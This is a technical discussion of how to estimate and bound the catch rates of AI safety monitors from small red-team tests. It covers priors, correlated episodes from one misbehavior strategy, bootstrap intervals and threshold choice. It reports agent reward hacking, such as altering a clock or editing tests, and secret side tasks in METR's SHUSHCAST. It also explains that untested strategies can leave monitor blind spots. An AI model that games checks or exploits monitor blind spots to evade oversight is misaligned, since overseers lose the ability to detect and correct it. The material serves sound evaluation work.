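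Suppose an earlier version of the monitor caught 190 of 200 episodes by the previous agent. The evaluator starts from a uniform prior, adds these results with some weight, and then tests the new version on 30 episodes by the new agent.

| Weight of old results | Estimate after 30 of 30 new catches | Estimate after 24 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 85% |
| 1 | 95% | 93% |

In the last column, the new version missed a fifth of the new agent's misbehavior, but giving the old data full weight still puts its estimated catch rate at 93%. The FDA warns of the same problem when adult trials are used to assess a drug for children, because adult data at full weight would often overwhelm the results of the children's trial.

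Partial pooling sets the discount from the variation among earlier results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use it for success rates on related tasks, such as coding in Python and in C++. They treat the rates as draws from a common beta distribution and estimate its mean and its strength, which is the number of imaginary episodes it contributes. If earlier monitors had similar catch rates, the estimated strength is high and the new monitor's estimate moves further towards their average. With a common mean of 95% and a strength of 20, a monitor that caught 24 of 30 episodes would get an estimate of 86%. Partial pooling can also be used across different misbehavior strategies.

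The evaluator can also mix two priors, for example by giving 80% weight to the optimistic prior, because earlier results were good, and 20% to the uniform prior, in case those results turn out to be irrelevant. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the weight on the uniform prior as the degree of scepticism about the old data. Bayes' theorem also updates the weights, according to how well each prior predicted the new result. After 30 catches in 30, the weight on the uniform prior falls to 2%. After 24 in 30 it rises to 30%, and after 18 in 30 it rises to 94%, at which point the evaluator is almost ignoring the earlier results.

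A power prior still discounts old results somewhat even when the analyst gives its weight a beta distribution and lets the data update it. Strong conflict between old and new results can push the weight to 0, but *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that even perfect agreement cannot push it to 1, however large the samples.

None of these methods corrects for a biased choice of old results. The FDA asks drug companies to set their criteria before searching for evidence, and to include evidence that counts against the drug. The same rule would matter for Gemini, which caught every scripted example of the two known exploits in Kezendirane's study but none of the third. A prior built from the known exploits alone would make Gemini's catch rate look much too high.

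### A weakness that the test has not found

An evaluator may worry that the monitor might fail to detect one whole kind of misbehavior, as METR's monitor seemed to when an agent altered the clock to make its program look faster. A beta prior can't express this specific worry, but a mixture prior can give the possibility its own probability.

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the monitor misses every episode of some kind, and that this kind makes up a share s of all misbehavior. Apart from this, the monitor performs equally well whether or not it has the weakness. The prior odds of a weakness are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each clean result is 1 − s times as likely with the weakness as without it, so after n catches in a row the odds are

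0.25 × (1 − s)^n

| Share of misbehavior affected | Probability of the weakness after 30 clean results | Clean results needed to bring it below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 31 |
| 5% | 5% | 63 |
| 2% | 12% | 159 |
| 1% | 16% | 320 |

Catching all 30 examples nearly rules out a weakness that makes a monitor miss 10% of misbehavior, but it hardly changes the probability of one that makes it miss 1%. The smaller weakness lowers the catch rate by only about one percentage point, but an agent that came to prefer the method the monitor misses could escape detection every time.

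These figures assume that each test episode is a fresh draw from all the kinds of misbehavior. If the evaluator instead picked one kind at random and generated all 30 episodes from it, the clean results would show only that the monitor catches that kind. The probability of a weakness affecting 10% of misbehavior would then fall from 20% to 18%, rather than to 1%. If the evaluator's method of finding examples never produces the affected kind, clean results don't lower the probability at all, however many there are.

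### Assuming the conclusion

An evaluator can choose a prior that already favors the desired answer. A developer who adopted Beta(59, 1) could claim, with 95% probability, a catch rate above 95% before testing the monitor at all. The Clopper-Pearson bound would require 59 real episodes with no misses to support a catch rate above 95% at 95% confidence. Developers have an interest in favorable results, and a few dozen examples will not outweigh a strong prior.

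Defenders of the prior usually reply that it is at least stated openly, so readers can replace it with their own. The FDA asks companies to fix the prior before the trial, report how many patients' worth of information it contains, and repeat the analysis with reasonable alternatives. Beta(59, 1) would not hold up under these requirements, because the report would show its 60 imaginary episodes next to the 30 real ones.

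Repeating the analysis with other priors also shows which claims the data can support. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that any single prior is open to dispute, and report the range of results from a set of priors. Suppose an evaluator allows every beta prior with one to three imaginary catches and one to three imaginary misses. After 30 catches in 30, the catch rate that the monitor exceeds with 95% probability lies between 82% and 91%. A claim of "at least 80%" holds under all of these priors, but "at least 90%" fails under some of them, including the sceptical prior. It holds under the uniform prior, which has one fewer imaginary catch and one fewer imaginary miss than the sceptical one.

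This reply is convincing only if the set of priors is wide enough. A developer could try a dozen smooth beta priors, find that they give similar estimates, and never consider that the monitor might have a hidden weakness. When a monitor has caught every example, the sensitivity analysis needs at least one prior that assigns substantial probability to such a weakness.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

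Software reliability researchers go beyond trying several priors by using conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic result.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) traces the problem to the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Experts could not agree that its protection software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the regulators accepted a weaker claim of one in 1,000. It was unclear how confident anyone was, or needed to be, in either figure.

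In the simplest case, an expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005 and says nothing more. The worst prior then puts 99% of the belief at exactly 0.0005 and 1% at certain failure. This makes the probability of failure on the next demand about 0.0105, about 20 times the expert's bound. The estimate falls quickly with evidence, since one success rules out certain failure. After 50 successes, the worst prior gives 0.00057. But the result can never fall below 0.0005, because the expert did not distinguish between values lower than that.

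Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a monitor's miss rate is at most 5%. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the chance that the monitor misses the next misbehavior episode is 14.5% before any test and 5.1% after it catches all 30 test episodes. With a uniform prior, the chance after the same 30 tests would be 3.1%.

Bishop and colleagues found one way to get below this floor. If the expert gives some probability to the software having no faults, the worst-case figure can keep falling as successes accumulate. They consider this belief reasonable for a very simple system with some formal proof of correctness. It seems hard to defend for a monitor that is itself a language model.

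Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to claims of the form "the failure rate is below c, with 95% probability". The assessor states a confidence θ that the system meets a stricter target, e. If the test is clean, the worst prior puts θ at exactly e and the rest just above c. These are the least favorable places that the stated belief allows. After n clean results, the probability that the claim is true is at least

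θ(1 − e)^n / (θ(1 − e)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − c)^n)

Suppose a developer designed a monitor to miss at most 1% of misbehavior and wants to claim that it catches at least 90%. The number of clean episodes needed to support this claim depends on how confident the developer can justifiably be that the monitor meets the 1% target.

| Prior confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% | Clean episodes needed to claim 90% |
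|---|---|
| 10% | 54 |
| 50% | 31 |
| 90% | 8 |

The Clopper-Pearson bound requires 29 tests, so a conservative analysis sometimes needs fewer than a standard one. Zhao and colleagues found the same for self-driving cars. A standard analysis needs 275 million miles without a death to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. A conservative analysis needs 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer, but 476 million with 10% confidence.

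The reduction in episodes disappears as the claim approaches the target. With 50% prior confidence, showing that the monitor catches 98.5% would take 582 clean episodes, compared with 199 for the Clopper-Pearson bound. No number of clean episodes could support a claim that the monitor catches more than 99%.

The figure of 8 episodes also depends entirely on the 90% confidence, which needs evidence of its own. A record of similar monitors that met the same target would be better evidence than careful engineering, if one existed. Povyakalo and Strigini point out that there is no scientific basis for inferring from a particular set of development precautions that software will fail less often than a stated threshold.

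Ordinary priors can contain a lot of unstated optimism. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many successes in a row would justify a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. A uniform prior requires 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and looked for the worst-case prior that matched them. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries between ranges. The roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior distributes probability within each range, an assumption few assessors could justify.

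The worst case can also be too severe to be useful. If the assessor specifies only how much belief to place in each of two ranges of failure rate, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero, no matter how many successes the test includes. This happens because the worst prior puts all the belief in the better range on a perfect system, which the failure rules out, and the rest on a system that almost always fails. The assessor can learn from a test with a failure only by justifying a more detailed prior.

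The worst case is still a useful check on a developer's public claim because it separates what the test showed from what the developer assumed. However, the calculations above all treat the test episodes as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also includes the assessor's doubts about independence in the worst case.

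## Correlated episodes from the same misbehavior strategy

A red team plays the attacker when a developer tests a system. It usually thinks of a few strategies for misbehavior, rarely as many as 40, and runs the agent many times on each. Forty episodes of one strategy share a plan, a task, a prompt and an agent, so the monitor tends to catch or miss them together. For example, a reasoning-trace monitor will catch nearly every episode if the agent writes the same giveaway sentence each time before it deletes a log file and the monitor recognizes that sentence, but it may miss nearly all of them if the agent never writes its plan down.

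In Kezendirane's scripted tests, an extreme case, Gemini caught every episode of the known exploits and none of the third. Pooling the 10 episodes of the known exploits with the 25 of the third gives a catch rate of 29%. With 25 episodes of the known exploits and 10 of the third, the same monitor would have scored 71%, so the pooled rate mostly reflects how many times the evaluator ran each script.

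### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Write p_i for the monitor's catch rate on strategy i, and p for the average of these rates over all the strategies the red team might have produced. The intraclass correlation, ρ, compares the variance of the strategies' catch rates with the largest variance they could have:

ρ = Var(p_i) / (p(1 − p))

ρ is 0 if the monitor has the same catch rate on every strategy, and 1 if it always catches some strategies and never catches the others. ρ is also the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes of the same strategy. For example, if a monitor catches 90% of misbehavior overall and ρ is 0.5, then after missing one episode it has a 55% chance of missing another episode of the same strategy, compared with 10% if the episodes were independent.

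Correlation makes a measured catch rate less precise. Suppose the test has k strategies with m episodes each, so that n = km. Score each catch as 1 and each miss as 0. Every outcome has variance p(1 − p), and every two outcomes from the same strategy have covariance ρp(1 − p). A strategy contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of its number of catches is

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

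Independent episodes would give m × p(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent episodes that would give an equally precise estimate.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this arithmetic on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. When a language model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of its score across samples was 2.7 percentage points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals that assumed independence had almost the same width in both designs, but their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

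None of these studies measured ρ for a monitor across misbehavior strategies, but other evaluations suggest a range. The templates in Qiu's study had a ρ of 0.74. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions built from a set of rules, found a ρ of about 0.90 among questions from the same rule. With about 45 questions per rule, the design effect was about 40 and the effective sample size about 130. Qiu found a typical ρ of only 0.03 to 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository. Those tasks come from real bug reports and have little in common beyond the codebase. Episodes that a red team generates from one prompt are probably more like template variants.

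A small ρ can still matter if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of a large benchmark into 14 subjects of about 860 questions each. For one pair of models, the correlation within subjects was below 0.04, but the design effect was 31.5.

If all the episodes come from one strategy, the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the number of correlated judgments needed to match n₀ independent ones:

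n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

When ρ is 0.1, an evaluator needs 9 correlated episodes to match 5 independent ones and 81 to match 9, but no number of correlated episodes can match 10 independent ones.

Running the monitor again on the same transcript adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times and found that the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model, doubling the number of ratings to 20 raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

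### Forty catches from four strategies

Suppose a red team devises four strategies and runs the agent ten times on each, and the monitor catches all 40 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the lower bound on the catch rate would be 92.8%. Replacing 40 with the effective sample size in the zero-miss formula gives an approximate bound for each value of ρ.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate lower bound |
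|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 21.1 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 66% |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 56% |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 47% |

Kaur (2026) warns against this shortcut in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The Clopper-Pearson method requires a whole number of independent trials, so it cannot take 7.3. The design effect describes how variance grows, which does not determine the probability of a perfect score. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each strategy has its own catch rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

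For the four strategies, with ρ at 0.5, the beta-binomial model gives a lower bound of 76%, compared with 66% from the approximation. But the 76% depends on the shape of the beta distribution. In the least favorable distribution with the same ρ, the monitor catches about half of the strategies every time and the rest about a third of the time. The red team could then measure a perfect catch rate by happening to choose four strategies that the monitor always catches. The lower bound under this distribution is 64%, so the approximation is close to the worst case but slightly too high.

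We can find a lower bound on the catch rate p that holds for every value of ρ and every distribution of p_i. The monitor catches ten episodes in a row from strategy i with probability p_i^10, which cannot exceed p_i, so the chance of a perfect score on four randomly chosen strategies is at most p^4. Setting p^4 to 5% gives a lower bound of 47%, the same as for four catches in four independent episodes. An evaluator who knows nothing about ρ can therefore count each strategy as a single test.

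Kaur argues that an expert who tests a model adaptively, sending a hundred prompts that each depend on the previous response, has run one trial. To run a second, the evaluator has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first attempt. By this standard, a red team that keeps refining one sabotage plan until it has 40 transcripts has also run one trial.

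### New episodes and new strategies

The 92.8% bound is valid for a narrower quantity: the monitor's average catch rate on new episodes drawn in equal numbers from the four tested strategies. If the episodes within each strategy are independent draws, the chance of a perfect score is the product of the four values of p_i^10, where p_i is the catch rate for strategy i. For a given average catch rate, this product is largest when all four rates are equal. An average below 92.8% would therefore produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time, however much the rates differ between strategies.

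The catch rate on a new strategy is a different quantity. It is the chance that the monitor catches an episode from a strategy that the red team has not tried, assuming that the tested strategies are a random sample of those it might devise. The two quantities respond very differently to extra episodes:

| Quantity, if the monitor misses nothing | Lower bound, 10 episodes per strategy | Lower bound, 100 episodes per strategy |
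|---|---|---|
| Average over the four tested strategies | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Weakest of the four tested strategies | 74% | 97% |
| New strategy, if ρ is 0.5 (approximate) | 66% | 69% |
| New strategy, for any ρ | 47% | 47% |

Running 360 more episodes shows that the monitor reliably catches these four strategies, but the developer is still almost as uncertain about whether it would catch a fifth. Reporting 99.3% as "the catch rate" is accurate only if future misbehavior will use the tested strategies.

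A developer who has just patched a monitor to catch a known exploit needs the catch rate on tested strategies. A safety claim about an agent that can choose its own method depends on the catch rate on new strategies.

### Resampling whole strategies

The cluster bootstrap is the most common way to build an interval that allows for correlation. The evaluator draws k strategies at random, with replacement, from the k tested and keeps all the episodes of each one, counting them twice if the strategy is drawn twice. The evaluator then computes the catch rate of this new set, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the evaluator must resample groups (here, strategies) rather than individual rows (episodes), because a bootstrap over correlated rows understates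 the variance just as an ordinary formula does.

Suppose the monitor caught all ten episodes of three strategies but only two of the ten from a fourth, for a total of 32 in 40. The usual estimate of ρ, which compares variation between strategies with variation within them, is 0.78. The design effect is then 8 and the effective sample size is 5. Different methods give very different intervals:

| Method | 95% interval |
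|---|---|
| Wilson, treating all 40 episodes as independent | 65% to 90% |
| Cluster bootstrap over four strategies | 40% to 100% |
| t interval from the four strategies' catch rates | 16% to 144% |

The t interval treats the four catch rates as four measurements. The spread of so few measurements is a poor estimate of the true spread, so the method multiplies the standard error by 3.18 instead of 1.96. The impossible upper end, above 100%, shows how little we can infer about other strategies from these four when one has such a different catch rate.

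*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) examines intervals for recall and similar measures when the same person wrote several of the texts being classified. Intervals calculated from a formula were accurate only after two corrections, one for the effective sample size and one for the small number of groups. Evaluators who use the design effect to make the first correction often leave out the second.

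The cluster bootstrap also becomes unreliable with few groups. In simulations for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, its nominal 95% interval covered the true rate 91% of the time with 12 groups and 92% with 15. A t interval covered it 93% to 95% of the time. Qiu found a steeper decline with smaller numbers:

| Groups in the test | Cluster bootstrap coverage |
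|---|---|
| 50 templates | 97% |
| 20 templates | 93% |
| 10 templates | 85% |
| 8 repositories | 91% |
| 4 repositories | 82% |
| 2 repositories | 53% |
| 1 repository | 0% |

When whole groups are resampled and there is only one group, every resample is identical to the original data, so the interval has no width. With two groups, the interval can be narrower than one that ignores the correlation. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) inserted errors into scientific papers and measured how many of them AI reviewers caught. For errors in reasoning, the best system caught 70%, with an interval of 64% to 83%. That result and those of the three other systems compared are consistent with a sample of only two papers, one with 14 inserted errors and one with 6. The ends of the interval would then be the best system's catch rates on the two papers, 9 of 14 and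 5 of 6. Treating the 20 errors as independent would give a wider Wilson interval, from 48% to 85%.

An interval from a handful of groups can therefore be narrow by chance. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) obtained narrow intervals by resampling five datasets, and cautions that the intervals are narrow because the five datasets happened to be similar, not because the effective sample was large.

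### When the monitor catches everything

The cluster bootstrap, like the ordinary bootstrap, gives an interval of zero width after a perfect score. The t interval also has zero width, because the four catch rates are identical.

This failure will be common for a good monitor. Suppose the true catch rate is 90% and ρ is 1, so the monitor misses every episode from one strategy in ten. A test of four randomly chosen strategies will include no missed strategy 66% of the time, and the bootstrap interval will then have zero width at 100%. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate in only 34% of tests.

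Some papers report zero-width intervals. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a leak rate of 0 for one of the setups it compares, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0. *DMAIC-Bench* is more careful with a score of 20 out of 20. It describes the bootstrap interval as degenerate, reports the count, and gives the exact lower bound of 86%, noting that this bound ignores clustering.

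The hierarchical bootstrap adds a second stage, in which the evaluator also resamples the episodes within each drawn strategy. Anglin found it more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but too cautious when each had written only a few. One reason is that the measured catch rates already vary with the choice of episodes, and the second stage adds that variation again. Like the cluster bootstrap, it does not help when the monitor catches every episode.

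Anglin's proposed fix for independent data is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling. An evaluator could extend this to strategies by adding an imaginary one that the monitor always catches and another that it always misses. For the four strategies that the monitor always caught, the interval would then run from 50% to 100%. This is far more sensible than an interval of zero width, but the lower end comes entirely from the imaginary strategy that is always missed.

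When an evaluator resamples tasks and only some of the tasks contain misbehavior, some resamples contain none and so have no catch rate. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They measured how often a model's written reasoning acknowledged a fact that had influenced its answer, such as a patient's sex in a medical diagnosis. Their hierarchical bootstrap resampled the cases and then the reasoning traces for each case. They discarded any resample in which too few cases passed their filter to define the score, and they reported a score only if at least 90% of the 10,000 resamples gave a defined score.

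This rule blocks the most fragile results, but it still allows catch rates based on too few tasks. Suppose misbehavior occurred in 2 of 20 tasks. About 12% of resamples would contain neither task, so the rule would block the result. If misbehavior occurred in three tasks, only 4% of resamples would be undefined and the result would pass, although three tasks are far too few for a reliable bootstrap. *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests how misleading context affects language models, also leaves undefined resamples out of its intervals, but it avoids the worst cases by including a model only if that model's data cover at least 20 separate sources.

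### Choosing what to resample

The unit an evaluator resamples determines which population the interval describes. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested eight monitors on 237 solutions to 79 physics questions. Three models each answered every question, so the three solutions to a question shared its wording and difficulty. The researchers resampled the 79 questions and kept each question's solutions together. With three solutions per question, the design effect would be only 3 even if ρ were 1.

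Their most relevant result for monitoring comes from a much smaller group of 24 solutions in which the final answer was correct but the reasoning contained an error. These solutions resemble reward hacks that produce an acceptable result by an unacceptable method. Telling the monitors the correct answer changed their average catch rate on these solutions by −8 percentage points, with an interval of −20 to +3. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The researchers treated the eight monitors as a fixed set, so it doesn't show how a different monitor would perform.

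Nguyen and colleagues resampled by paper, because errors inserted into the same paper share its style, field and exposition, and a reviewer that catches one is more likely to catch the others. This works well for their main result, which is that the best system caught 72% of errors across 24 papers, with an interval of 66% to 77%. The trouble with reasoning errors arose because so few papers contained any.

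In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a probe that detects reward hacking while an agent writes code. They tested it on 40,552 episodes, 7,944 of which contained an attempt to cheat. They computed their intervals by resampling the programming problems 2,000 times, with the trained probe and the labels held fixed. The intervals measure how much the results would vary on other problems of the same kind.

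They do not show how well the probe would detect other ways of cheating. In the part of the evaluation where the agent could edit its own tests, 98.2% of the cheating episodes involved changing them, so resampling problems still gives nearly all the same kind of cheating. METR's bootstrap has a similar gap because it does not account for the choice of side tasks, the hidden goals that its agents pursue. When episodes share both a problem and a strategy, the evaluator has to account for both groupings, but if an evaluation includes only one or two strategies, the bootstrap has almost nothing to resample at the strategy level.

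Readers cannot make any of these corrections if evaluators publish only totals. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model produced a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The rate per prompt lies between 0.3% and 3.1%, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* computed a Wilson interval as if there had been 52 observations, because its researchers had kept only the overall rate for 670 generations from 52 prompts. Evaluators who lack the results for each strategy can reasonably do the same for a catch rate, with the number of strategies as n.

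### Hierarchical models and the missing ρ

A hierarchical beta-binomial model, the kind behind the partial pooling in the previous section, describes variation both between strategies and within them. The strength of its beta distribution, counted in imaginary episodes, carries the same information as ρ:

ρ = 1/(1 + strength)

A strength of 20 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.05, and a strength of 1 to a ρ of 0.5. The evaluator puts priors on p and ρ, then updates both with the data. Unlike the bootstrap, the model gives an interval of sensible width after a perfect score. It also directly predicts the catch rate for a new strategy.

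However, a perfect score is not enough to estimate ρ. The usual estimate compares variation between strategies with variation within them, and both are zero when the monitor catches everything, so the formula divides zero by zero. The model's likelihood doesn't determine ρ either. If p is 99.9%, the chance of a perfect score on the four strategies is 96% when ρ is 0 and 99.6% when ρ is 1, so the result barely distinguishes between them. If p is 90%, the chances are 1.5% and 66%. A perfect score is therefore consistent with a very good monitor and any ρ, or with a mediocre monitor and a high ρ.

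The lower end of the interval then depends on the ρ that the evaluator assumes. With a uniform prior on p, there is a 95% probability that the monitor's catch rate exceeds 93% if ρ is 0, 77% if ρ is 0.5, and 55% if ρ is 1.

Giving ρ its own prior does not remove this dependence. Averaged over a uniform prior on p, the perfect score is about eight times as likely when ρ is 1 as when ρ is 0, so the estimate of ρ would move towards high values, as it would if the data showed clustering. The shift comes from the uniform prior on p, which gives weight to low catch rates and so makes 40 independent catches unlikely. A prior that already put p close to 100% would produce almost no shift.

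The evaluator can instead take ρ from other data. Qiu estimated it from 15 source questions outside the main test, then multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage on the concentrated tests rose to between 93% and 98%, including the test with 10 templates, where the cluster bootstrap had reached 85%. For SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, Qiu estimated ρ from earlier systems' results on the same tasks, and coverage was 94% to 95%, even for tests that drew on a single repository.

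For a monitor, the equivalent would be an earlier red-team exercise in which it missed some episodes and the evaluator recorded results by strategy. After a perfect score, the evaluator would have to put the borrowed ρ into the beta-binomial bound, because a Wald or bootstrap interval would have zero width and multiplying that width would not change it.

The borrowed value of ρ may also be wrong. Across systems tested on SWE-bench, most values lay between 0.007 and 0.073, and Qiu warns that an estimate for one model may not suit another. Small pilots add further error, and few red teams have 15 distinct strategies to spare for one. With six source questions, Qiu's predictions of how much the standard deviation would grow ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. With 15, they ranged from 11% too low to 16% too high.

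The pilot and the main test must also use different strategies. Qiu first split the mathematics templates into two halves within each difficulty level, then found that many templates in one half came from the same original questions as templates in the other. For one of the two scores, this overlap had made the correction look better than it was. A red team could make the same mistake by treating a subtler version of an old sabotage plan as a new strategy.

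### Splitting a budget between strategies and repeats

If inventing strategies took no effort, the best design for estimating the catch rate on new strategies would run only one episode per strategy (m = 1), because that minimizes the design effect for a fixed number of episodes. Forty catches from 40 strategies would support the full 92.8% lower bound.

In practice, a new strategy takes effort to design, while another run of an old one costs little. Let a new strategy cost c times as much as an episode, and let B be the total budget, measured in episodes. Then B = k(c + m). The variance of the measured catch rate is

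(p(1 − p)/k) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

More episodes per strategy shrink only the second term in the brackets. The first term, ρ, stays the same until the evaluator adds strategies. Replacing k with B/(c + m) shows that the evaluator should minimize

(c + m) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the best number of episodes per strategy:

m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a new strategy uses as much of the budget as ten episodes, the best number of episodes per strategy, m, is about 9 when the within-strategy correlation ρ is 0.1, 3 when ρ is 0.5, and 1 when ρ is 0.9. The total budget determines how many strategies the evaluator can include but does not affect the best m.

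The original test of four strategies with ten episodes each would cost 80 units at this price. Other ways to spend at most 80 units give the following results, if ρ is 0.5 and the monitor misses nothing:

| Strategies | Episodes per strategy | Effective sample size | Approximate lower bound | Bound for any ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 2.0 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 30 | 3.9 | 46% | 22% |
| 4 | 10 | 7.3 | 66% | 47% |
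| 5 | 6 | 8.6 | 71% | 55% |
| 6 | 3 | 9.0 | 72% | 61% |
| 7 | 1 | 7.0 | 65% | 65% |

The largest sample in the table, 70 episodes of a single strategy, supports the weakest claim about new strategies. The approximate bound changes by only a few percentage points between four and seven strategies, so an evaluator can choose a good design without a precise value of ρ. The bound that holds for any ρ depends only on the number of strategies, so it is tightest for seven strategies with one episode each. But an evaluator cannot estimate ρ from that design, because no two outcomes come from the same strategy.

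Qiu found the same diminishing returns in the mathematics problems. With 20 templates, going from 5 to 10 problems per template would double the size of the test but reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

To show a catch rate of at least 90% on new strategies without assuming anything about ρ, a red team needs to test 29 strategies with no misses. If it has tested only four, running more episodes of those four cannot substitute for testing the other 25.

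## Uncertainty from choosing the threshold and tuning the monitor

Evaluators often report a catch rate "at a 5% false-alarm rate", which they estimate from two samples. They first run the monitor on innocent episodes to find the threshold that flags 5% of them, then count the misbehavior episodes that score at or above that threshold. The intervals in the previous sections include only the uncertainty in the count. They are calculated as if the threshold were known exactly and nobody had used the same misbehavior episodes to design the monitor.

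### How innocent episodes move the catch rate

Suppose an evaluator has 120 innocent episodes and 30 misbehavior episodes. A 5% false-alarm rate allows six false alarms, so the threshold is the sixth-highest innocent score. The seven highest innocent scores are 0.90, 0.72, 0.55, 0.40, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.12, which puts the threshold at 0.30. Of the misbehavior episodes, 21 score at least 0.30, six score between 0.12 and 0.30, and three score lower. The catch rate is 21/30, or 70%.

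Suppose the monitor had given one of those innocent episodes a score of 0.05 instead of 0.30. The sixth-highest innocent score would then be 0.12, and the catch rate would rise to 27/30, or 90%. Changing one innocent score would therefore raise the catch rate by 20 percentage points, even though all the misbehavior scores stay the same.

The threshold's true false-alarm rate is also uncertain. If the innocent episodes are independent and their scores have no ties, a threshold set at the sixth-highest of 120 scores has a true false-alarm rate between 1.9% and 9.5% in 95% of samples.

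Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, give a formula that combines the two sources of error for medical tests. With n misbehavior episodes, N innocent episodes, a true catch rate p and a false-alarm rate α, the variance of the measured catch rate in large samples is about

p(1 − p)/n + s² × α(1 − α)/N

The first term is the usual binomial variance. In the second term, s is how many percentage points the catch rate changes when the false-alarm rate changes by one percentage point.

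For example, suppose innocent scores follow a normal curve and misbehavior scores follow the same curve shifted up by 2.5 standard deviations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the catch rate is 80% and s is about 2.7.

| Misbehavior episodes | Innocent episodes | Error from misbehavior sample | Error from threshold | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 7.3 points | 5.3 points | 9.0 points |
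| 300 | 120 | 2.3 points | 5.3 points | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 1,200 | 7.3 points | 1.7 points | 7.4 points |
| 300 | 1,200 | 2.3 points | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |

The errors are standard deviations. Extra innocent episodes did not help Kezendirane estimate the catch rate because the threshold was fixed at 0.5. They do help when the evaluator derives the threshold from a false-alarm rate, and they are usually much easier to collect than misbehavior. A stricter false-alarm limit requires more of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, s rises to about 15, and the evaluator needs about 750 innocent episodes to get the same threshold error as with 120 episodes at 5%.

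### METR's evaluation and its corrections

In January 2026, METR published a prototype evaluation called SHUSHCAST, in which an agent works on a main task while secretly completing a side task. The evaluation had six main tasks, such as looking up election results on Wikipedia, and nine side tasks, such as installing a package with a known severe vulnerability. METR set a separate threshold for each agent-monitor pair so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent did only the main task. It then measured how often the agent completed the side task without the monitor flagging the run.

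METR notes that even with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine the threshold. With the threshold held fixed, its 95% intervals were between 0 and about 10 percentage points wide. When the bootstrap also re-estimated the threshold, some were about 50 points wide, so wide that they could hardly distinguish a good monitor from a poor one.

Even the wider intervals may be too narrow. The innocent runs come from at most six tasks, so they are probably correlated, like episodes of one misbehavior strategy. In three of the tasks, the agent has to extract a secret from a smaller model, which may look suspicious even when the agent is following instructions. If these tasks produced most of the high innocent scores, they would largely determine the threshold for every other task.

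METR has also corrected its results twice. It first reported that monitors, on average, caught GPT-5 in 39% of runs without seeing its reasoning and in 92% with it. METR changed these figures to 30% and 88% later in January, then to 52% and 80% in July. The July correction reduced the benefit of seeing the reasoning from 58 points to 28, but the post's introduction still reads "over 50 percentage points". METR's broader finding still holds, because the benefit for GPT-5 remains much larger than the 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

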